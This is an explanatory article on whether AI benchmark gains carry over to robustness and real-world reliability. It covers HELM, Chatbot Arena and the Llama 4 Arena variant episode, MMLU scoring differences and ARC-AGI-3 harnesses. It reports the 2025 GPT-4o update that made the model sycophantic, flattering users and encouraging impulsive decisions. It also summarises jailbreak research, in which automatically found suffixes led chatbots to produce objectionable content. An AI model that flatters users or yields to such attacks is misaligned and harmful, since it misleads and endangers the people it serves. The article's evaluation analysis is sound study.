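# Whether AI benchmark gains carry over to robustness and real-world reliability

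## What the 2023 report said, and the terms needed to test it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The best-known benchmarks test large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. Companies usually publish a new model's benchmark scores beside those of older models and competitors, and the scores have risen steeply for years. Higher scores don't guarantee that a newer model handles badly typed requests better, answers the same question more consistently, or does more useful work in an office or a clinic. Researchers disagree about how well benchmark gains predict these improvements.

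The *State of AI Report* (2023), an annual slide deck from Nathan Benaich's venture capital firm, Air Street Capital, brought this worry to a wide readership in October 2023. Its list of key themes opened with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, beating every other LLM on benchmarks and on exams for humans. The list ended with a warning that standard LLMs "often struggle with robustness" and that judging models by "vibes" isn't good enough. Testing that warning requires separate definitions of "robust", "consistent" and "reliable", because people use these words almost interchangeably even though a model can easily be one without being the others.

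### How a score comes about, and what it leaves out

Suppose a housing association wants a language model to read tenants' repair messages and mark each one "urgent" or "can wait". To choose between models, the staff collect 200 old messages, and two experienced repair managers agree on the right mark for each. This is a benchmark. The messages are its tasks, and its scoring rule gives one point for each mark that matches the managers'. Last year's model matches on 168 messages and scores 84%. This year's matches on 180 and scores 90%, a gain of six percentage points.

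That 90% depends partly on how the test was set up. Someone wrote the prompt, the instruction the model receives before each message, and decided whether the model could look up a tenant's earlier complaints and how many attempts it got. The harness is evaluators' term for the software and settings around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts and limits on time or money. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. Benaich's slides include the example of Optimization by Prompting, a method in which a language model writes and refines the prompts. The resulting prompts beat human-written ones on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the reasoning tasks of Big-Bench Hard, sometimes by over 50%.

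Whether a gain looks sudden or gradual also depends partly on the scoring rule. Stanford researchers studied abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They found that over 92% of the reported cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules that produce jumps instead of smooth increases. When they scored new models with smoother rules, the sudden abilities became gradual improvements. Benaich and his team note that others dispute the researchers' conclusion, but the scoring rule affects how a gain looks either way.

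Capability is what a model can do under given conditions. The 90% is evidence that the model can usually tell a burst pipe from a squeaky hinge when given these messages and this harness.

Robustness is how well that performance holds up under perturbations, which are changes to the task that should leave the right answer unchanged. For example, a model should give the same answer to "There has been no heating since Sunday" and "heatin off since sunday??". Suppose the staff put typing errors into all 200 messages, and the new model drops from 90% to 78% while the old one drops from 84% to 82%. The old model is now the better choice for tenants who type carelessly, even though the new one scored higher on the benchmark. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), also ties robustness to consistent performance across diverse inputs, and sorts the causes of failure into limits of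 the model, weaknesses in its data, and outside attackers. The last category causes some confusion, because a model's resistance to deliberate attacks and its tolerance of typing errors are different things to measure.

Consistency is whether a model gives the same result on repeated runs of the same task. Language models normally pick each next word partly by chance, so an identical message can get different marks on different runs. Two models can both score 90% and still differ in consistency. For example, model A might get the same 180 of 200 messages right on every run, while model B has a one-in-ten chance of error on each message in every run. Over five runs, A would be right every time on 180 messages, but B on only about 118, because 0.9⁵ is roughly 0.59.

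Evaluators write the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. On pass^5, A scores 90% and B scores 59%. On pass@5, A still scores 90%, but B scores almost 100%. A programmer who can run five attempts through an automatic check and keep one that works might well prefer B. The housing association has no automatic check for urgency, so it would rather have A. A's mistakes fall on the same messages each time, so staff can learn to watch for them.

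Reliability is the broadest of these properties. It includes robustness, consistency, whether a system can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. Recognizing likely failures depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. If the model reports 80% confidence in its marks on 50 messages, about 40 of those marks should be right. The benchmark doesn't measure harm, so it deducts one point both for sending a plumber to a squeaky hinge, which wastes a visit, and for leaving a smell of gas until Thursday, which could kill someone.

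CoDoC, a medical system in Benaich's slides, shows how much self-knowledge can help. It learns when to rely on an AI model's reading of a medical image and when to hand the case to clinicians. In breast cancer screening, it cut false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers, compared with the British practice of two readers and an arbitrator, and reduced clinical workload by 66%. An accuracy score for the reading model would not measure CoDoC's own contribution, which is deciding when to trust the reading.

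The remaining term is transfer, which means that a gain on a benchmark carries over to other conditions or to real work. The new model scored six points higher on old messages. Next winter tenants will send photographs, describe two faults at once, or write in a language that none of the 200 messages used. The association can find out whether it then misses fewer emergencies only by counting the ones it misses.

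Transfer can fail because the test lacks construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability its makers claim it does. For example, if nearly every urgent message in the set happens to contain the word "leak", a model can score well by spotting the word. Transfer can also fail because of contamination, where a system has had access to the test questions or answers, in training or during the test, and its score rises without any rise in ability. A benchmark can also reach saturation, where the score no longer separates the models, as when several of them match the managers on 198 or 199 messages. Saturation tends to happen first for frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date.

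All these terms also apply to agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. In the example, an agent would read the message, check the tenant's record and book the plumber, and it could go wrong at any step.

### What Benaich and his team actually claimed

The 2023 edition, the sixth in the series, came out on 12 October 2023. Benaich wrote it with Othmane Sebbouh, Alex Chalmers and Corina Gurau, and its roughly 160 slides cover research, industry, politics, safety and predictions. *2023年人工智能发展现状报告*, a Chinese blog's repost from November 2023, preserves the short launch text in full, and the training company CFTE reproduces the same list of themes. The seventh theme is that evaluation is getting harder "as standard LLMs often struggle with robustness" and that, given the stakes, a "vibes-based" approach isn't good enough. Both copies have the same wording, including the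 misprint. The trade outlet IT Brief (2023) also reported the remark when covering the launch.

"Vibes" is slang for informal testing, in which someone tries a few prompts and forms an impression. In 2023, many people who built software on these models had little other evidence to rely on. That December, the developer Simon Willison said that he sometimes put words in a prompt in capitals for emphasis but had no good way to tell whether it helped. He called the result "Vibes Based Development".

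The slides put the claim differently. Their executive summary says "it's becoming increasingly hard to evaluate SOTA models consistently" (SOTA means state of the art), followed by "Vibes won't suffice." This claim is about how hard the models are to evaluate and doesn't attribute any weakness to them.

Slide 32, "Vibe check", names two public leaderboards as the apparent standard for comparing models, one from Stanford (HELM) and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The team observes that users tend to disregard leaderboards and trust their vibes. As evidence it jokingly cites "the omniscient machine learning source of truth, X/Twitter", not a survey of users. Benaich also joked in his launch essay for Air Street Press (2023) that vibes have "the utmost scientific and engineering grounding", and he made no claim about robustness. TIME (2023) treated the point as a description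 of the industry, reporting that vibes-based evaluation was growing more common as formal tests became less definitive.

Slide 155, titled "Standard LLM benchmarks struggle with consistency", is about inconsistency in how models are measured. A metric depends heavily on the code that computes it, so scores on the same metric from different software libraries are hard to compare. Human comparison of answers is slow and expensive, and gets harder as the models improve. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models as graders, but these models may favour their own answers.

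The slide's title, "Standard LLM benchmarks struggle with consistency", shares most of its words with the launch text's "standard LLMs often struggle with robustness". The launch sentence may well be a compressed version of the slide, with "benchmarks" dropped and "consistency" swapped for a near-synonym. As far as is known, nobody at Air Street Capital has confirmed this. If so, the compression turned a claim about benchmarks into a claim about models. When a benchmark gives inconsistent results, the fault is in the benchmark, and the model being tested may be perfectly consistent.

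Air Street Capital has rewritten the official page for the *State of AI Report 2023* (Benaich, 2023). The page no longer includes the remark about robustness, although it does list reliability among the questions that remained open in 2023. The remark is also missing from the 2023 findings in the reference summary that Benaich publishes for the *State of AI Report* series.

The sentence may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from the studies the deck compiles, since the team never presented the deck as original research. An early slide calls it "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen" and says the goal is to start an informed conversation. The last pages disclose that the team invests in or advises some of the companies whose work it cites.

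### The evidence in the slides

The most dramatic failures in the slides come from deliberate attacks. In one study, researchers used an automatic search to find near-gibberish strings that led ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to produce objectionable content when added to the end of a forbidden request. In another, attacks that exploited two general weaknesses of safety training succeeded in over 96% of the cases evaluated. The text of the slides describes no experiment that reworded a standard benchmark's questions and measured how far scores fell.

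The case that bears most directly on benchmark gains concerns the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by exploiting a blind spot in KataGo. A system can evidently be superhuman by the usual measure and still fail badly in a situation that its usual opponents never create. Because attackers search for such situations deliberately, results of this sort show how bad the worst case can be but give little idea of how often ordinary users will meet it.

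The slides have better evidence for their point about judging models on "vibes" than the joke about Twitter. Researchers at Berkeley trained small models to imitate the output of larger ones, and the resulting models had an impressive style but were often inaccurate. Someone who tries a few prompts will notice the style first. The slides also acknowledge uncertainty about transfer in one place, where they say that open coding models such as WizardCoder-34B held up against ChatGPT on coding benchmarks but that their performance "in production" was still to be determined.

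*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley and the company Samaya AI, comes closest to an everyday robustness test. Developers were then competing on context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic advertised 100,000 tokens (word fragments) for Claude, and OpenAI 32,000 for GPT-4. Liu's team tested whether models could use their full context length. They gave a model a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document from the front of the stack through the middle to the end. The document's position was the perturbation, since the question and the right answer stayed the same.

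Accuracy was highest when the document containing the answer came first or last, and lower when it came in between. With twenty documents, GPT-3.5 answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that document came first and about 54% when it was in the middle, slightly below the roughly 56% it got with no documents. Accuracy also fell as the input grew longer. The open models in the study, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, had more trouble than GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3.

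The study tested 2023 models, so its numbers don't indicate how current models perform. It still supports the launch sentence better than anything else in the deck. It also shows why the advertised context length of 16,000 tokens was a poor guide. That figure measures how much text fits, but a buyer could easily assume that the model will also use the text it is given.

The other study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on maths questions, code, medical licensing questions and several other tasks. OpenAI was updating its models without announcing the changes, and users complained that prompts that had worked in spring no longer did. The headline result seemed to confirm their complaints. GPT-4 correctly answered whether given numbers were prime 97.6% of the time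 in March and 2.4% of the time in June.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "not prime" would get none. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime too, while the June version tended to answer "not prime" for every number, prime or composite. They took this to mean that neither version could really test for primes, and that the default guess had changed between March and June. Chen and his colleagues had measured a change in behaviour, which readers mistook for a loss of capability. The housing association's test would have the same flaw if all 200 messages were urgent, because a model that marked everything urgent would score 100%.

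Chen's team later revised the test to include composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. On an even mix of primes and composites, giving the same answer every time scores 50%, so the June figure fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The March figure fits it less well, because 84% is far above that baseline. Chen's team attributed part of the drop to the June version being less inclined to follow instructions to reason step by step, which would also be a change in behaviour. There is therefore strong evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed in those three months, but only weak evidence that it became less able.

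Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the distinction between behaviour and ability was little help to someone whose software depended on the March version, since a change in either could break their product. But the distinction matters a good deal when choosing a fix, because a better prompt may restore a behaviour, while only a better model will restore a lost ability.

### HELM, which already scored robustness

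HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), one of the two leaderboards on the "Vibe check" slide, comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It had been measuring robustness since November 2022, almost a year before the complaint about robustness in the launch text. Benaich and his team describe it as 42 scenarios (roughly, individual benchmarks) and 59 metrics, in categories that include accuracy, robustness, fairness and bias. HELM is meant to measure as much as possible and let users decide which trade-offs they can accept. The team reports none of HELM's robustness results.

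HELM's procedure is easy to follow with the repair messages. Software makes altered copies of each message, with typing errors, changed capitals and similar small edits that preserve the meaning. The model marks the original and all the copies, and the message counts as correct only if every one of those marks is correct. Formally, if *s* is the score for one answer and *T* is the set of edits, including no edit at all, the robustness score over *n* messages is

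(1/*n*) Σᵢ min over *t* in *T* of *s*(model's answer to *t*(*x*ᵢ), right answer *y*ᵢ).

Because the rule takes the worst result for each message, the robustness score can never exceed plain accuracy, and the gap between them is the useful number. A model with 90% accuracy and 87% robustness handles rewording well. If its robustness were 60%, it would get 30% of the messages right as originally worded but wrong in at least one rewording.

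When the Stanford team ran 30 models through HELM, the more accurate models were usually more robust too, with some large exceptions. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA was the third most accurate, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% under the perturbations.

HELM's edits are mild changes that software can make automatically, and a good robustness score on them doesn't show that a model can handle a message in another language or one that describes two faults. HELM also doesn't measure how models perform when people use them at work. Its more lasting contribution was probably the principle that every model should take every test, with the results in one public table. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) later applied that principle to safety tests.

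### The question left open

Later work has argued more strongly for the HELM pattern, in which robustness mostly follows accuracy. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a range of datasets, paraphrasing the questions and varying how randomly the models chose words. They argue that models learn tasks in a similar order, that an easy task stays easy however someone phrases it, and that a model which gets close to a high score on a task is in effect robust on it. If they are right, the 2023 warning would have been fair about the many tasks that models then did passably, but would stop applying to each task as scores on it approached the maximum. It would still hold for tasks that models have only just begun to manage.

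That picture is more hopeful than the one in the launch text and can be tested, but it covers only rewordings of the same task. A model can give the same answer to every paraphrase of each of the 200 repair messages and still misjudge the photographs that arrive in January, or be wrong about the gas leak every time. A gain of six points might come from better judgement, a better prompt, a leaked answer key or a lucky run, and each would carry over to next winter's messages to a different degree. The question is therefore which kinds of gain predict dependable use, and under which conditions.

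## Trying a model informally

Most people get to know a new model through informal testing. At the housing association, a manager might paste in twenty repair messages, agree with all twenty marks and tell colleagues that the new model is ready. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*. They found that 82% had tested models this way, and 86% said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so they don't represent the general public. Impressions from informal testing contain information, but usually much less than the person forming them believes.

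### What a clean run is worth

If the manager's twenty messages are a random draw from the ones tenants send, and the model gets a share *p* of all such messages wrong, the chance that it gets all twenty right is (1 − *p*)²⁰. A model that gets one message in ten wrong would therefore get through the manager's trial without a mistake about 12% of the time.

Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate, *p*, at which a clean run would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. So after twenty successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the association gets 100 messages a week, that could mean about fourteen wrong marks every week.

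| Successes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For the longer runs, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. Showing a failure rate under 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 messages if one of them fails. Few people trying out a model in a chat window send close to 299 messages.

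Rare emergencies are even harder to test. If one message in fifty mentions gas, a random sample of twenty has a two-thirds chance of including no gas messages, in which case the manager would learn nothing about how the model handles a gas leak.

Comparing two models also takes more trials than people expect. Suppose one model marks 8 of 10 messages correctly and another marks 6 of a different 10. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. There are 38,760 ways to spread the 14 correct marks over the 20 messages, and 14,400 of them give each model seven. The other 24,360 produce a gap of 8 to 6 or wider in one direction or the other, so *p* ≈ 0.63. Two equally good models would show such a gap more often than not, so this result is no evidence that one is better.

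Similar scores in a small trial don't show that two models are equally good. If one model really gets 80% of messages right and the other 60%, the weaker one will still tie or win in about 22% of ten-message trials.

### Biases that more messages won't cure

The arithmetic applies to random messages, but informal testers write their own. To measure how much this can matter for coding questions, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 problems from each of two standard coding benchmarks and had language models rewrite them for four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. Other language models then compared pairs of answers from each user's point of view.

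With the original wording, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of the beginner's comparisons against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. With prompts written the way a beginner might write them, it won 77%. For the advanced user, its win rate fell from 91% to 58%. Rewrites that the researchers didn't tailor to anyone barely changed the results, so the tailoring seems to have caused the shifts. The users and judges were simulated, so I don't expect the exact percentages to hold for people. But two careful testers could plausibly reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of models.

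A beginner who prefers the model that suits beginners is choosing well for their own use. Informal testing is less reliable when the tester is choosing for other people. The manager writes complete sentences and knows what a stopcock is, but many of the tenants don't, so a model that works well for the manager may not work well for them.

Knowing which model is answering can also bias the tester's judgement. Someone who has just read that a model tops the rankings will probably judge its answers generously and blame a mistake on a badly worded question.

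Fluent writing is easy to mistake for correct content. In the survey, 92% of respondents said they judged answers by correctness and 59% by clarity, but correctness takes more knowledge or effort to judge than clarity. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

People also remember some answers better than others. If the model identifies carbon monoxide as a possible cause of a tenant's "funny headaches near the boiler", the manager will talk about it for months, but nobody will mention the squeaky hinge it wrongly marked urgent. Impressions can mislead people even about their own work. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down.

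Finally, most informal trials leave no record. When the next version arrives, the manager no longer has the messages, the exact prompt or the old answers, so she can't repeat the trial. She can't tell whether the new version is better, or whether the company has quietly changed the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, a website started at UC Berkeley in 2023 and later renamed LMArena and then Arena, collects impressions from the public on a large scale. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called it "the go-to place for vibes-based evaluation". A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

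This solves several of the manager's problems. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and voters don't know which model wrote each answer. Some try to find out by asking the models their names. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform filters out those conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that the answer on the left had an advantage in these comparisons, as did models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

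The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that statisticians also use for sports. Each AI model gets a score, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that a voter prefers one to the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

Two models with equal scores are each expected to win 50% of their comparisons, and a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%. Software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The formula can also predict results for two models that voters never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and is expected to win 76% of their comparisons. The prediction can be wrong if voters like A and C for unrelated reasons, or if the votes are a skewed sample of each model's performance.

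Voters still choose the prompts and judge by reading, so the score measures what they like. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the effect of style on the score from the effect of substance. They added style to the scoring formula as if it were another competitor. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). They did the same for headings, bold text and lists.

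Length had the largest effect of any style factor. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Tone also mattered in Arena's 2025 follow-up, *Sentiment Control*, where "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point lead.

These analyses are observational, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A long answer may win because it shows its reasoning, and correcting for length would then discount some real quality. The correction still seems worthwhile. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting platform that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

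### Llama 4 and the private variants

A company that knows what Arena voters like can build a model to suit them. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta hadn't released, as Willison noted in a correction to his post *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

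LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

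In partial defence of Meta, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. In an interview recounted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4's published benchmarks in general that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

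The released model performed fairly well. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks. But a buyer who chose it because Maverick placed second on the Arena would have been relying on votes for a different model.

Meta had also been testing models privately on the Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million battles and 243 models, and counted 27 anonymous variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs tested none. Companies could see the scores of all their variants and publish only the best.

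Picking the best score among several variants inflates the result even if the variants are identical, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, which is wide enough that the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average.

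LMArena objected to much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with each other. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result takes advantage of this kind of noise. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed.

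The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from testing twenty in their main text. LMArena replied that these figures come from a simulation and depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

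LMArena is probably right that luck is a small and temporary part of the problem. New votes don't correct for tailoring models to voters' tastes, though, because new voters probably also prefer long, cheerful answers. LMArena considers it a good thing that the Arena helps companies find their best model, and this is true for users who share the voters' preferences.

Singh and colleagues also tested transfer more directly by training versions of a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues respond in part by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and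 the Arena. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several anonymous model variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its score stabilizes. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on variants, perhaps three at a time, but the policy includes neither.

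Other rules are stricter than in 2025. If a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that wants a score at launch for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Once a public model enters testing, nobody can stop the test or suppress the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses another of the paper's complaints. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version, keeps all of these rules. The rules would make a repeat of the Llama 4 mix-up much harder, but a company can still try many variants and release the one that voters like best.

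Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. These measures have also needed fixes. Until 30 September, the score for responding to corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit.

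### The GPT-4o update that felt slightly off

The best-documented argument for taking impressions seriously comes from OpenAI. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

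OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Before a release, the company tests the model on sets of questions, checks its safety and runs an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The update generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

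OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the vibe checks.

The A/B test had the same weakness as Arena votes. It recorded what people liked at the time, and people often like flattery. For this update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. OpenAI thinks the added ratings probably contributed to the problem.

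However, the testers gave only a vague warning about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight to give their unease. It was at least a reason to look more closely before launch. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and the company began adding one afterwards.

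Informal testing is most useful for finding failures that a benchmark misses because its makers didn't think of them. These failures can suggest what to measure next. A few trials can also be enough to reject a model. If a model failed only 1% of the time, the chance of two or more failures in twenty random messages would be under 2%. A manager who sees two failures therefore has good reason to doubt a claim of 99% accuracy, even though twenty successes would have been only weak evidence for it.

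### A better informal trial

The association could greatly improve the manager's trial in an afternoon. She should first explore freely, trying odd messages and writing down anything that surprises her, and then use different messages for the scored trial. Scoring the models on messages she found because the new model failed on them would be unfair to that model, since she never searched for the old model's failures in the same way.

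For the scored part, she should choose the messages before seeing any answers, preferably at random from the archive, and add a separate group of messages about gas leaks and other rare emergencies. A colleague can run both models, remove their names and randomize which answer appears on the left. She may still recognize a model by its style, but she won't see a famous name next to its answers.

A scoring sheet should put the mark for correctness first, with separate columns for clarity and tone. Separate columns are not enough on their own. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring each quality separately made language models better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. The manager's sheet will work better if it already contains the right answers, agreed on by two people who know the job.

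Giving both models the same messages also makes a difference between them easier to detect, because she can ignore every message that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose they differ on six of the twenty and the new model is right on all six. If the models were equally good, a split that one-sided would happen about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The chance would be about 6% for five out of five and 50% for two out of two.

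She should save the messages, the prompt, the settings, the exact model version, the date and every answer. When the next model comes out, a colleague can rerun the trial in a few minutes and see which marks have changed.

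## Reading a published score

A colleague can see exactly what the manager measured by reading her saved trial, but a published score usually comes with much less detail. Companies print the score beside a model's name, but it depends on the model, the harness, the tasks and the grading. To know whether a gain will carry over, a reader has to find out which of these changed. The details tend to be in footnotes or in the system card, the document where a company describes a model's tests and risks.

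| What to look for | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company may have tested a version it doesn't sell, as Meta did with Llama 4 |
| Harness | A model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to start afresh at every step |
| Prompt | Worked examples or advice to reason step by step can raise accuracy |
| Tools | A model that can run code can check its own arithmetic |
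| Attempts | Some tests count the best of several tries, or tell the model when it is wrong |
| Compute | More time and more tokens let a model search for longer |
| Grader | A program, a person and another model may mark the same answer differently |
| Who ran the test | Developers choose the settings and have an interest in the result |

### Three MMLU scores for one model

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* investigated the gap by comparing three programs that score models on the same MMLU questions.

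| Model | Original Berkeley code | Stanford's HELM | EleutherAI's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by almost eight points with the Berkeley code but lost by almost four with the code from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower with EleutherAI's code than with Berkeley's, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 7 points higher, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one version to the other.

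The prompts differed only slightly (EleutherAI's left out the line naming the subject, for example), but the scoring rules differed more. The Berkeley code compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest, even if the model would have written something else. HELM scores the answer the model writes, so a model that writes "Zygote" instead of a letter gets no credit. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

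None of these rules is a mistake, but scores are comparable only when they come from the same program. HELM's rule is closest to what the housing association needs, because the association's software has to read the mark that the model writes. EleutherAI's contributors soon changed their code to match the original.

Benaich and his team complained about this kind of inconsistency that year, and it persisted. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompts, and cited a Google post about Gemini Ultra.

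### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few moves it needs compared with human players. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that makes the test, published results from two harnesses on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

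The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, replaces earlier material with a shorter version, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it acts.

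| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results for each harness and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter adds between 36 points (maximum effort) and 80 points (low effort). The 99.9% run was cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

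OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for these features in July. It found that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI says tests should use these settings because ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both do.

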